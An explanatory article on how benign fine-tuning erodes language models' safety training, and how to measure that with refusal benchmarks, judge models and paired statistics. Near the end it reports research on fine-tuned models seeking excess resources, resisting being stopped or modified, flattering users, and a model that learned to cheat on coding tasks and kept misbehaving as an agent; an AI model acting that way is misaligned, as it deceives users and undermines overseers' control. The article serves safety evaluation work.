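# Preserving safety training when language models are fine-tuned on growing amounts of data

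## Safety training and later fine-tuning

Fine-tuning further trains an existing language model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Companies use it to adapt a general-purpose model to a task, a field or a house style. It is usually called customisation when someone other than the original developer does it. Before releasing the starting model, its developer has usually trained it to refuse harmful requests or answer them safely, and tested the result. Customisation can undo part of this safety training, even when the new examples contain nothing harmful and the customiser means well. Researchers call the measured drop in safe behaviour after fine-tuning "safety degradation", and no known method reliably prevents it.

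### How a model acquires its safeguards

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. In pre-training, the developer sets these weights by running at least billions of tokens of text through the model and, after each batch, adjusting the weights slightly to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next.

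A pretrained model is good at continuing text but poor at following instructions. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, because many web pages are lists of questions. It also has no particular tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Developers address both problems in a second phase called post-training.

Post-training usually starts with instruction tuning, in which the developer trains the model to reproduce good answers already written for a set of prompts. Preference training follows. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and the main model is then trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the second model and trains the main model directly on the pairs. Preference training is safety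 training when the prompts are harmful requests and the preferred answers are refusals or safe replies. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) describes RLHF and DPO as the typical ways providers train their models to refuse such requests before release.

Safety training changes the same weights that store a model's grammar, arithmetic and knowledge of French, so changing those weights later for another purpose may also change the model's tendency to refuse. A company can add filters that block certain prompts or answers, but these are separate programs, and a copy of the weights does not include them.

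### Who fine-tunes, and why

Many customisers start from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and alter. Nobody has an exact count of the resulting models. An August 2026 report from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing such models, listed 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen family alone, with roughly 180 to 210 new ones a day, according to Constellation Research. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that the number was above 300,000. Such counts can include copies that were only converted to run on smaller machines, with no new training. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) excludes the common converted formats and any model with five downloads or fewer. By its count, Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, so how well Alibaba's safety training survives further training now matters for most new derivatives.

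Other customisers use a fine-tuning service. In the older kind, the customer uploads examples, the model's owner trains on them privately, and the customer can use the resulting model but never holds its weights. OpenAI offered this for GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023 but is now phasing the service out. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access to the self-serve platform in May 2026, and the remaining active customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models.

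Newer services host open-weight models and leave more to the customer. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes a service that offers models of 4 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The company runs the hardware, while the customer supplies the data and writes the training loop, including the loss function. The customer also makes safety decisions that the owner of a closed model could once have made centrally.

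Developers sometimes fine-tune a model because prompting is not enough. In *What I learned from companies training their own models*, Lorica (2026) describes C3 AI, a software company whose internal programming system does not appear in public training data. Looking up the relevant documents and adding them to the prompt produced an 11% pass rate on the company's own coding test. Frontier models with agents and tools reached about 60%, but took around two minutes to respond. Fine-tuning puts the knowledge or habit into the model's weights, so it doesn't have to be in every prompt.

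Thomson Reuters, which sells legal and tax products, went further and launched its own model, Thomson, in August 2026. The company says it spent $40 million on the model. Its announcement described the model's foundation only as open-source. Constantin (2026) reports in *Thomson Reuters built its own AI model on Alibaba's Qwen* that the company's chief technology officer, Joel Hron, identified the foundation as Qwen, which the team had first "realigned" into an intermediate model called Snowdon. Most of the money went on people, infrastructure and two years of preparation. Lorica reports that the final training run used less than $450,000 of computing.

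### What the training optimises

The most common form of customisation is supervised fine-tuning, which works much as instruction tuning does. Each training example, or record, has a system prompt *s* (standing instructions to the model), a user's message *u* and a target answer *a*. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the whole procedure in one line. With *m* records, and with θ for the weights of the safety-trained starting model, training looks for the change Δθ that makes this sum as small as possible:

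$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p\left(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta+\Delta\theta\right)$$

Here *p* is the probability that the changed model gives to the target answer, given the prompt. The sum is the loss, and each term grows from almost nothing when *p* is near 1 to a large value when *p* is near 0.

A phone repair shop might train a model to direct customers to the right form. In one training record, the system prompt describes the shop, the user reports a cracked screen and asks which form to fill in, and the target answer is "Form B7". If the answer is three tokens long and the starting model gives those tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.25, their product is 0.025, and the record adds 3.69 (the negative natural logarithm of 0.025) to the loss. After some training, the probabilities might be 0.95, 0.9 and 0.9. Their product is then 0.77, and the record adds only 0.26.

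Two versions of the tuned model could both give "Form B7" a probability of 0.77, even if one still refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent and the other has begun to explain it. Their losses on this record are identical, and the same holds for the shop's whole dataset if every record is about phones. No term in the sum depends on the size of Δθ or on how the model responds to a prompt outside the data, so the loss favours neither version.

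Any protection the old behaviour has comes from starting training at θ and moving away from it in small steps. Three settings govern how far training moves. The learning rate sets the size of each step, the batch size is the number of examples used to compute each step, and the number of epochs is the number of complete passes through the data. With 8,000 examples and a batch size of 16, one epoch takes 500 steps and five epochs take 2,500. These numbers are ordinary. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained for five epochs on question-and-answer datasets of about 8,000 to 11,000 examples.

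Developers generally choose fine-tuning settings by trying several and keeping whichever performs best on held-out examples of the task. Safety can therefore be missing from both the training loss and the test used to choose between runs. Developers who want to know whether their model still refuses harmful requests have to test that separately.

### LoRA

Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, and each customised version is as big as the original. Many customisers instead use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small pair of added matrices.

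Most of a model's weights sit in large rectangular grids of numbers, or matrices. A matrix with 4096 rows and 4096 columns holds 16,777,216 weights. LoRA leaves this matrix, W₀, alone and adds to it the product of two thin ones:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If the rank is 16, A has 16 rows and 4096 columns, and B has 4096 rows and 16 columns. A reduces the 4096 numbers from the layer below to 16, B expands those 16 back to 4096, and the model adds the result to W₀'s output. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of trainable weights as the rank times the sum of the matrix's inputs and outputs. In this example, that is 16 × (4096 + 4096) = 131,072, or about 0.8% of the full matrix.

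The savings can be far larger than that. *LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced the method, reported that it trained 10,000 times fewer parameters than full fine-tuning on GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, and used a third of the memory. The added pair, called an adapter, is small enough to store and share separately, and removing it restores the original model.

Freezing 99% of a model's weights does not guarantee that it keeps 99% of its behaviour. The product BA is a full 4096 by 4096 matrix, so adding it can change all 16.8 million entries, though only in patterns that 16 directions can express. The adapter is also active on every prompt, including those unrelated to phones.

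### Forgetting

Lorica recounts that before building Thomson, Thomson Reuters tried commercial models and fairly simple LoRA fine-tuning. The tuned models improved at the target tasks but got worse at other things.

When a neural network trains on a new task without examples of the old ones, it loses some of its ability at the old ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting. The tasks share weights, so a training step that helps with contracts may hurt something else. The usual precaution is to keep some general material in the training data. Thomson Reuters trained its final model on a mixture of 200 billion tokens and had evaluations that could detect if the model was improving in law while declining elsewhere.

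The model also learned to refuse harmful requests during earlier training, and nothing in the fine-tuning loss prevents it from forgetting this. Qi and colleagues offered forgetting as one possible reason for safety degradation, alongside a tension between training a model to be helpful and training it to be harmless. In the contracts case, a legal publisher whose model becomes worse at summarising will probably hear about it from its own staff within days. The publisher is less likely to hear that the model has become worse at refusing, because hardly anyone at the company sends it harmful requests.

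### Well-meant customisation

Benign fine-tuning means fine-tuning on data with no harmful content and with no intent to weaken safeguards. A firm that fine-tunes on years of unread customer chats may have no such intent but still include harmful answers, in which case the fine-tuning is not benign. People can also fine-tune a model to remove its safeguards deliberately, which is a separate problem that calls for different defences.

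A benign customiser will usually accept a precaution that takes little time or money and leaves task performance intact. The greater difficulty is that they have little reason to suspect trouble. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning on commonly used, harmless datasets could weaken the safeguards of both Llama-2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They give the example of a chatbot for high-school students. The customiser starts from a model with a good safety record, trusts that record, and trains on educational material. If the safeguards weaken, nothing in the training process shows it, and the students may be the first to find out.

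The developer's safety tests in that case were sound, but the public used a different set of weights from the one tested. With open weights, the developer may not even know that the second set exists. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of model downloads on Hugging Face go to models that have been through at least two rounds of derivation. When someone customises one of those models, the original developer's test results describe a version from at least two rounds earlier.

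## Measuring safety before and after fine-tuning

Safety degradation is a difference between two measurements, so a customiser has to test both the starting model and the fine-tuned one. In the usual test, the customiser sends a model several hundred harmful requests, and a second model, the judge model, labels each answer. The harmful-response rate is the share of requests that the model answers harmfully. Two of the open-weight models discussed below started with rates of roughly 5% and 27%, so a rate of 8% after fine-tuning would be worse than the first model's starting rate but better than the second's.

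### Keeping the conditions the same

The developer's published score is a poor substitute for measuring the model before fine-tuning, because small differences in set-up, such as the system prompt, can change the result a lot. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) gave Llama-2 250 harmless questions, such as where to buy a can of coke, that resemble harmful ones. The model fully refused 38% of them with its original system prompt and 14% without it.

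Chat formatting also affects safety scores. Chat models expect special markers around each turn of a conversation. In *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) found that Llama-2 and Gemma complied with harmful requests 7 to 30 percentage points more often when the tester left these markers out, while Llama-3 barely changed. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) showed that the maximum answer length could change scores by up to 30% when the tester scored answers by searching for set phrases. They fixed the length at 512 tokens.

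Both tests should therefore use the same prompts, system prompt, chat format, answer length and temperature (the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token). The phone repair shop would test both the starting model and the fine-tuned model with the system prompt it plans to deploy. Otherwise the comparison would mix the effects of the prompt and the training.

The customiser should also measure over-refusal, because a model that refuses everything has a perfect harmful-response rate of zero. Coherence needs a check too, because a model that can no longer write sentences may score well or badly for reasons unrelated to safety. The task score will show whether a run preserved safety because it hardly trained the model.

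The test prompts have to stay out of the training data. *ufakzeka-1* (2026) documents a small Turkish model. An early version failed 4 of 18 harmless questions that resembled harmful ones. The developers added those exact questions to the training data, and the next version passed all 18. They concluded that they had measured memorisation. They then trained on many other phrasings and used code to keep the test's own templates out of the training data.

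### The main test sets

SORRY-Bench has 440 harmful requests, ten in each of 44 categories. Xie and colleagues balanced it this way because earlier collections had about three times as many requests about fraud as about self-harm. The categories run from terrorism to unqualified legal advice, and users can drop those they consider acceptable. A legal publisher would probably have to drop the legal advice category, since most of the 56 models in the original study answered those questions and the publisher's own product is meant to answer them.

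*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) contains more than 330,000 question-and-answer pairs that people labelled under 14 kinds of harm. The labellers judged each question and answer together and counted a pair as safe if it carried no risk in any of the 14 categories, so a dangerous question could pass if the answer steered the user elsewhere. They agreed on "safe" or "unsafe" about 82% of the time, so an automatic judge has no perfectly clear standard to match. *BeaverTails* also includes a separate set of 700 prompts for testing models.

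HarmBench and StrongREJECT come from research on attacks, in which someone disguises a harmful request to get it past a model's safeguards. A customiser can send the same requests undisguised. HarmBench has 510 behaviours, 400 of them text-only, and Mazeika and colleagues reserve 410 for final testing so that nobody tunes a defence on them. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, chose 313 requests that the major providers all prohibit and that have checkable answers. Their judge model decides whether the model refused and rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each on a scale rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

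$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

A refusal scores zero, and so does nonsense. An answer that rates 0.75 for being specific and 0.25 for being convincing scores 0.5.

XSTest is the usual test of over-refusal. It has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones, most of which are small edits of the safe ones. For example, a question about how to kill a Python process becomes one about how to kill a person. A model that answers the safe prompts and refuses the unsafe ones is not relying only on alarming words like "kill".

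### Refusal judges and harmfulness judges

A refusal judge decides whether an answer gives substantial help with the request. Under Xie and colleagues' definition, an apology followed by working instructions counts as help, while "Sure" followed by nothing useful counts as a refusal. They call the share of answers that count as help the fulfilment rate. A harmfulness judge, such as Meta's Llama Guard, decides whether the content is dangerous. The two judgments differ when a model declines the dangerous part of a request but offers general, safe information on the subject.

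Many studies grade how unsafe each answer is. *DataShield* (2026) has GPT-4o score answers from 1 to 5, counts 4 and 5 as unsafe, and repeats the evaluation with a Gemini model. It calls the share of unsafe answers the attack success rate, even though the fine-tuning data it studies need not involve an attacker.

To test such judges, Xie and colleagues labelled 7,040 answers by hand and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. GPT-4o scored 0.79, and a small Mistral model fine-tuned on some of the human labels scored 0.81. Searching for refusal phrases scored 0.37. Souly and colleagues found that phrase-searching overstated harm by 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, while their own judge was off by 0.01. Phrase-searching is especially risky after fine-tuning, because a model that has learned a new style may also word its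 refusals differently.

Even a good judge model's verdicts depend on its instructions. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote twelve versions of the same judging instructions and gave them all to one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The harmful-response rate for a single set of DeepSeek V3 answers ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Much of the disagreement came from copyright requests, where the rate varied by 39.6 points, compared with at most 5.4 points in any other category.

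Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, argues that a judge's biases cancel out in a before-and-after comparison as long as they are the same for both models. For example, a judge that is three points too strict both times still gives the right difference. The argument fails if fine-tuning changes the form of the answers and the judge handles the new form differently, which has happened.

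### Four models and five datasets

Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned two Llama models and two Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on five harmless datasets. Alpaca contains general instructions. The other four have answers that a program can check: school maths (GSM8K), science questions with worked reasoning (Science10k), multiple-choice science (ARC) and true-or-false reading questions (BoolQ). They tried four LoRA settings for each pair of model and dataset and tested the model after each of five epochs.

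The 1,840 harmful prompts comprised all 440 from SORRY-Bench, 700 from the BeaverTails test set, 500 more from BeaverTails chosen as clearly harmful, and the 200 unsafe prompts from XSTest. Llama Guard 3 classified whether responses were harmful, and SORRY-Bench's fine-tuned Mistral judge classified whether they were refusals. The table gives the percentage of responses that Llama Guard classified as harmful. For each fine-tuned model, it uses the version with the best task accuracy, which is the one a customiser would normally keep.

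| Model | Before | Maths | Science | Multiple choice | True or false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 10.7 | 17.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.0 | 8.5 | 14.2 | 48.7 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 35.8 | 7.1 |

Harm generally rose in the first or second epoch and then fell, while task accuracy kept improving. By the last epoch, only the smallest model was more harmful on average than when it started. The two 8-billion-parameter models ended about where they began, and Qwen3-4B, which initially gave harmful answers to more than a quarter of the requests, often ended safer. Vishnubhotla and colleagues do not know why safety recovers. A researcher who stopped after one epoch would have reported more damage than one who trained until the task score levelled off.

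The 48.7% and 35.8% in the table both come from multiple-choice training, where every target answer is a single letter. Models trained this way often replied to harmful requests with a single letter too, and Llama Guard labelled many of these replies unsafe. The judge also marked a Llama model trained on true-or-false questions unsafe for answering "FALSE" to a request for help destroying evidence of a murder. Here the judge's errors do not cancel when comparing scores before and after fine-tuning, because the starting model replied in sentences.

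The one-letter answers don't show whether the safety training survived. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting perplexity alongside every safety score. They computed it with GPT-2, an older language model. Perplexity is higher when GPT-2 assigns a text a lower probability, and very high values suggest nonsense. They also suggest rewriting the safety prompts in the format of the fine-tuning task, so that a model fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions is tested on harmful multiple-choice questions.

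The choice of test set mattered even when the answers were readable. Llama-3.1-8B trained on maths ended well below its starting rate on SORRY-Bench and above it on the clearly harmful BeaverTails prompts. The judges differed too. On models trained on Alpaca, the refusal judge generally counted more failures than Llama Guard did, since an answer can comply without being dangerous. For the smallest model, the two measures often moved in opposite directions as training went on. (The study also tested SafeLoRA, a method for repairing fine-tuned models.)

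### Repeating the same run

A year earlier, three of the same researchers had asked how much a safety score moves when nothing important has changed. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Alpaca and on Dolly, another general instruction dataset, using 14,624 examples from each. They repeated every run with five random seeds. A seed is a number that determines the computer's random choices, such as the order in which the model sees the examples, and there is no reason to prefer one seed over another.

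After four epochs on Dolly, the Llama model's harmful-response rate on SORRY-Bench ranged from 73% to 82%, depending on the seed. Testing one unchanged model five times also gave different results, and the spread was generally wider for fine-tuned models than for starting models. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased the average rate for the Llama models but made no visible difference for Mistral. The ranges for different seeds overlapped so much that a team with only one Llama run could have reached the opposite conclusion about temperature.

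All of these fine-tuned models scored worse than their starting models. The paper describes both starting models as instruction-tuned, but it links to the pretrained versions, which Meta and Mistral release separately. If the study used those, they had little safety training to lose, and the results would be better evidence about noise than about degradation.

Fraser and colleagues also found that harm rose or stayed level with more epochs, whereas it generally fell in the later study. The earlier study used a learning rate ten times smaller, larger batches and only the refusal judge. The choice of judge may explain part of the difference. In the later study, according to the refusal judge, Llama-3.2-1B also complied more as training continued, even though its answers became less harmful according to Llama Guard.

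The team also trained Llama on the same questions with answers it had written itself. The rate rose far less, which suggests that the new content or style of the answers did more damage than the training itself. They also measured the toxicity of answers to hate-speech requests, which a count of refusals does not show. Training on Dolly made Mistral's answers more toxic on average, while Llama complied more often but its average toxicity changed little.

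OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, gave harmful responses less often after fine-tuning than before. According to OpenAI's training log, the company evaluated the fine-tuned model against its usage policies before enabling it. OpenAI may also have added other safeguards. A customer of a closed service can measure the result but can't separate the effect of the training data from that of the provider's actions.

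Repeated training costs money, and many customisers will train only once. They should then be suspicious of small differences between training methods. In the *ufakzeka-1* project, three runs of one recipe with different random seeds scored 75.2, 80.2 and 81.2 for helpfulness, a spread nearly as wide as the 75 to 82 range of the model's previous fourteen versions across every recipe.

### Sampling error and paired comparison

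Even with a perfect judge, the score depends on which harmful requests happen to be in the test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the prompts as a random sample from all the requests that the test could have included. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* independent prompts harmfully, the standard error of that share is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and the 95% interval is *p* plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. At a rate of 5%, the interval is about plus or minus 2.4 points on 330 prompts and 1 point on 1,840. A measured 5% on the smaller test is therefore compatible with anything from 2.6% to 7.4%.

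Suppose a starting model answers 16 of 330 prompts harmfully and the fine-tuned model answers 26 harmfully. The rate has risen by 3.0 points, from 4.8% to 7.9%. If the customiser treats the two scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. This gives an interval of plus or minus 3.7 points, so the rise could be due to chance.

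But both models answered the same prompts, and the customiser can compare them one by one:

| | Fine-tuned model safe | Fine-tuned model harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Starting model safe** | 302 | 12 |
| **Starting model harmful** | 2 | 14 |

Score each prompt +1 if the answer became harmful, −1 if it became safe and 0 if nothing changed. The average is still 3.0 points. The standard error now comes from the variation in these differences, *d*:

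$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(d)}{n}}$$

Most of the differences are zero, so the variation is small. The interval shrinks to plus or minus 2.2 points, giving a rise of between 0.8 and 5.2 points, which excludes zero. The 14 prompts that both models answered harmfully added noise to each separate score, and pairing removes it. Pairing only requires keeping the individual answers, and it helps most when the two models tend to fail on the same prompts, as a model and its fine-tuned version often do.

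The same arithmetic gives the number of prompts a test needs. A test has an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 2.8 standard errors. If the models disagree as often as in this example, detecting a 3-point rise takes about 360 prompts, and a 1-point rise takes about 3,300. Tests of this size are too small to detect very rare but severe failures.

Averaging several sampled answers to each prompt also reduces the noise from randomness in the models' replies. In an example from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), the paired standard error on a 164-question test is about 4 points with single answers and 1 to 2 points with averaged ones. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier scores, since that changes the behaviour under test. He also warns against counting paraphrases or translations of one question as independent prompts. On one reading test with many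 questions per passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, handles both paired and grouped prompts.

All of these intervals describe one trained model and one judge. They don't account for variation between training seeds or for errors by the judge, such as mistaking a letter for a threat.

### What refusal tests leave out

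A model can refuse every request in SORRY-Bench and still flatter its users, mislead them or resist being switched off. Kaplan tested for some of these behaviors in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5-9B, a model that can reason step by step before answering. He used 35 harmful requests from HarmBench, 30 questions about whether the model would seek more resources or access than its task needed, and 30 about whether it would accept being stopped or modified. He worded each of these 60 questions six ways.

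After fine-tuning on 6,000 correct medical answers, Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 19 percentage points, and Qwen's fell by 31 with its reasoning switched off. The test used so few requests that it could reliably detect only changes of roughly 20 points or more, and Kaplan had not planned these comparisons in advance. The same training produced no clear increase in resource-seeking, so a combined safety score might hide the drop in refusals.

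Kaplan also trained the models on subtly wrong medical advice, which a company might collect by accident if nobody reads its data. When three quarters of the answers were wrong, Qwen with reasoning on looked almost the same as the version trained on correct advice. With reasoning off, the same weights chose the acceptable answer on the resource questions 30 percentage points less often. A customiser who may later shorten or disable reasoning to save money should test with reasoning on and off. It is also worth recording when a model runs out of tokens before answering. Even after training on correct advice, Qwen did this at least once on 30% of the questions, while the starting model almost never did.

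Other traits need their own tests. Kaplan cites Nghiem and colleagues (2026), who found that long fine-tuning on harmless instructions weakened models' resistance to sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. He also cites MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who studied a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. After further safety training, the model behaved well in chat tests but still misbehaved when using tools as an agent. A company that fine-tunes a model to issue refunds or edit files therefore needs to test it on those tasks in a test environment. General test sets are also poor measures of harms specific to the company's field.

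## How safety changes as the fine-tuning data grows

Fine-tuning on a hundred harmless examples can undo most of a model's refusals, yet in other experiments 1,600 examples changed almost nothing. As training continues, the harmful-response rate may keep rising, level off, or rise and then fall. Nobody has found a formula that uses dataset size to predict how much safety a model will lose.

### What "more data" can mean

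Suppose the phone repair shop has trained on 1,000 examples and wants a longer run. It could write 3,000 more and train on all 4,000, or go through the same 1,000 four times. Both runs take 200 steps at a batch size of 20, but the first uses four times as many distinct examples.

Some researchers measure fine-tuning data in tokens rather than examples. *Accidental Vulnerability* (2025) gives the size of Alpaca as 52,002 examples and 6.57 million tokens, or about 126 tokens per example. At that length, 100,000 tokens is about 800 examples. A token count can include repeats, since a long training run goes through a small dataset more than once.

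The shop could also change the model more with the same data and number of steps by raising the learning rate or training all the weights instead of a LoRA adapter. Safety studies rarely report how far the weights moved, so readers have to infer it from the learning rate and training method.

Experiments often change the number of examples and the number of training steps together. A researcher who trains on 100 examples and then on 5,000, for five epochs each time, takes fifty times as many steps in the second run. If the second model is less safe, either the new examples or the extra steps could be responsible.

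### One epoch on ordinary datasets

In 2023, Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo for one epoch on Alpaca and on the smaller Dolly dataset. They also connected Llama-2 to an image encoder and trained it on LLaVA-Instruct, a set of conversations about pictures. Their test, now known as HEx-PHI, had 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. GPT-4 scored the harmfulness of every answer from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rates below are the percentages of answers that scored 5.

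| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5 | 31.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5 | 23.9 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6 | 12.1 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0.0 | 18.8 |

The same model has different starting rates because Qi and colleagues used each dataset's own system prompt, both before and after training. Every rise is far larger than the sampling error on 330 prompts, but the 4-point gap between Alpaca and Dolly for Llama-2 is not, assuming the two scores are independent. Alpaca has more than three times as many examples as Dolly, but the two also differ in content, so even a clear gap would not show the effect of size alone.

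After fine-tuning on any of the datasets, both models were consistently more likely to comply with requests about malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than with other harmful requests. Someone who fine-tunes a model and tests it on few requests in those four categories could underestimate how much safety it has lost.

For Llama-2, these runs followed the official recipe, with a learning rate of 0.00002 and a batch size of 128, so one epoch on Alpaca took about 400 steps. When Qi and colleagues raised the learning rate to 0.00005 and cut the batch size to 64, 32 or 16 on the same dataset, the model generally became more harmful. They suggest that larger and less stable updates pushed it further from its safety training. A batch size of 16 also means eight times as many steps per epoch, which may account for part of the effect.

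Training on Alpaca for more epochs did not steadily raise the rate of harmful answers. Qi and colleagues think that an overfitted model, one that has learned its training examples too closely, also gets worse at answering harmful requests. If so, the rate could stop rising even though the model has not become more cautious. The same may be true of the fall that Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured after an initial rise, over five epochs of training.

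### From 100 to 5,000 examples

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, varied the number of distinct examples. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 100, 500, 1,000 or 5,000 Alpaca examples, for five epochs and with two random seeds. They used GPT-4o mini to judge the models' responses to the HEx-PHI requests, and call the harmful-response rate the attack success rate. The table gives their results for the standard instruction-tuned models, including scores on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%.

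| Model and method | Harmful, before | Harmful, 100 examples | Harmful, 5,000 examples | MMLU, before | MMLU, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, all weights | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 68.6 | 28.0 |
| Llama, LoRA | 6.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 | 68.6 | 65.3 |
| Qwen, all weights | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 | 74.3 | 50.6 |
| Qwen, LoRA | 7.3 | 4.5 | 9.1 | 74.3 | 71.7 |

When Guo and colleagues trained all the weights, the first 100 examples caused nearly all the damage to safety, and increasing the data to 5,000 examples added little or nothing. The results were much the same for a Llama model that they had first given extra safety training with DPO. Its rate rose from 0% to 67.0% after 100 examples and was 67.9% after 5,000.

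Fine-tuning the standard models with LoRA on 100 examples did not measurably reduce their safety, but their rate of harmful responses rose as the dataset grew. The rate also rose in four other models, which Guo and colleagues had first trained on extra refusals. In all six LoRA comparisons, the rate was 5 to 42 percentage points higher at 5,000 examples than at 100.

The flat curve for full training is hard to interpret because the run damaged much more than the Llama model's refusals. By 5,000 examples, the model's MMLU score had fallen almost to chance. A model in that state may answer both harmful and ordinary requests poorly, which could hold the measured rate down. The LoRA models kept most of their general knowledge, so their rising curve is easier to interpret as a loss of safety.

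These results also show that the number of examples alone is a poor guide to how much safety changes. Guo and colleagues' run on 100 examples produced a rate of 75% after only 25 steps, while Qi and colleagues' earlier study found 16% after one epoch on Alpaca, or about 400 steps. The studies used different models and judges, but Guo and colleagues also used a learning rate two and a half times as high and a much smaller batch. Because they trained for five epochs at every dataset size, adding examples also added steps, so their results don't separate the two effects.

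### Inside a single run

Researchers can also track how safety changes as the data grows by testing the model at several points during one run. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) did this for 40 LoRA runs, covering eight models and five harmless datasets, in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. Each run made a single pass through 1,600 examples in batches of eight. They measured the rate of harmful responses, which they call harmful compliance, on 288 requests.

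In 22 of the 40 runs, the final rate was at least 10 points above the starting model's. The median rise in those runs was 9 points after 200 examples, 18 after 400, 20 after 800 and 22 after 1,600. In the other 18 runs, the median change was zero at every check. The rising medians therefore show how the damage progresses in runs where safety fails, not the average effect for all customisers.

Doubling the data from 800 to 1,600 examples added only 2 points, but the training schedule may explain some of this. Cao and colleagues gradually lowered the learning rate to almost zero by the end of the run, as many developers do, so the second half of the run accounts for only about a fifth of the summed learning rate. In a run planned for 3,200 examples, the learning rate would still have been high at 800, and the model might have kept losing safety for longer.

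The kind of data mattered much more than the amount. After fine-tuning on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, Llama-3.1-8B answered 34% to 59% of harmful requests, depending on the random seed, up from 0.7%. After 1,600 school maths problems from GSM8K, it answered 0.3%. Across the seven models in the main experiment, three instruction datasets (Alpaca, Dolly and a coding version of Alpaca) raised the rate by at least 10 points in 54 of 63 runs. GSM8K and MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, hardly changed the rate for most models. But GSM8K raised it by 23 to 35 points for OLMo-2-13B, so a task dataset may not be harmless for every model.

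Cao and colleagues also trained all the weights of two models on the instruction datasets, again with 1,600 examples. The range rose from 34–59% with LoRA to 54–84% for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 23–34% to 41–71% for Qwen3-8B. The amount of data was the same, so the difference must come from the training method and its settings. This fits the idea that a larger change to the model reduces safety more, though nobody measured how much the weights changed.

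The random seed also had a large effect. Three runs that differed only in their seed ended a median of 5 points apart, and 26 points apart in one case, which is more than enough to hide the effect of doubling the data.

### Six training objectives and up to 800,000 tokens

All the runs so far used ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, asked whether the training objective, the quantity that training tries to minimise, changes the result as the run gets longer. They compared six, including supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The other four work as follows:

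- ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) combines the supervised loss with a comparison between a preferred and a rejected answer.
- Conditional fine-tuning puts a tag such as "safe" or "unsafe" in front of each prompt, and uses a tag again when the finished model is running.
- Inoculation prompting adds an explicit request for bad behaviour to half of the training prompts, so that the model associates such behaviour with being asked for it.
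- KL-regularised fine-tuning adds a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model.

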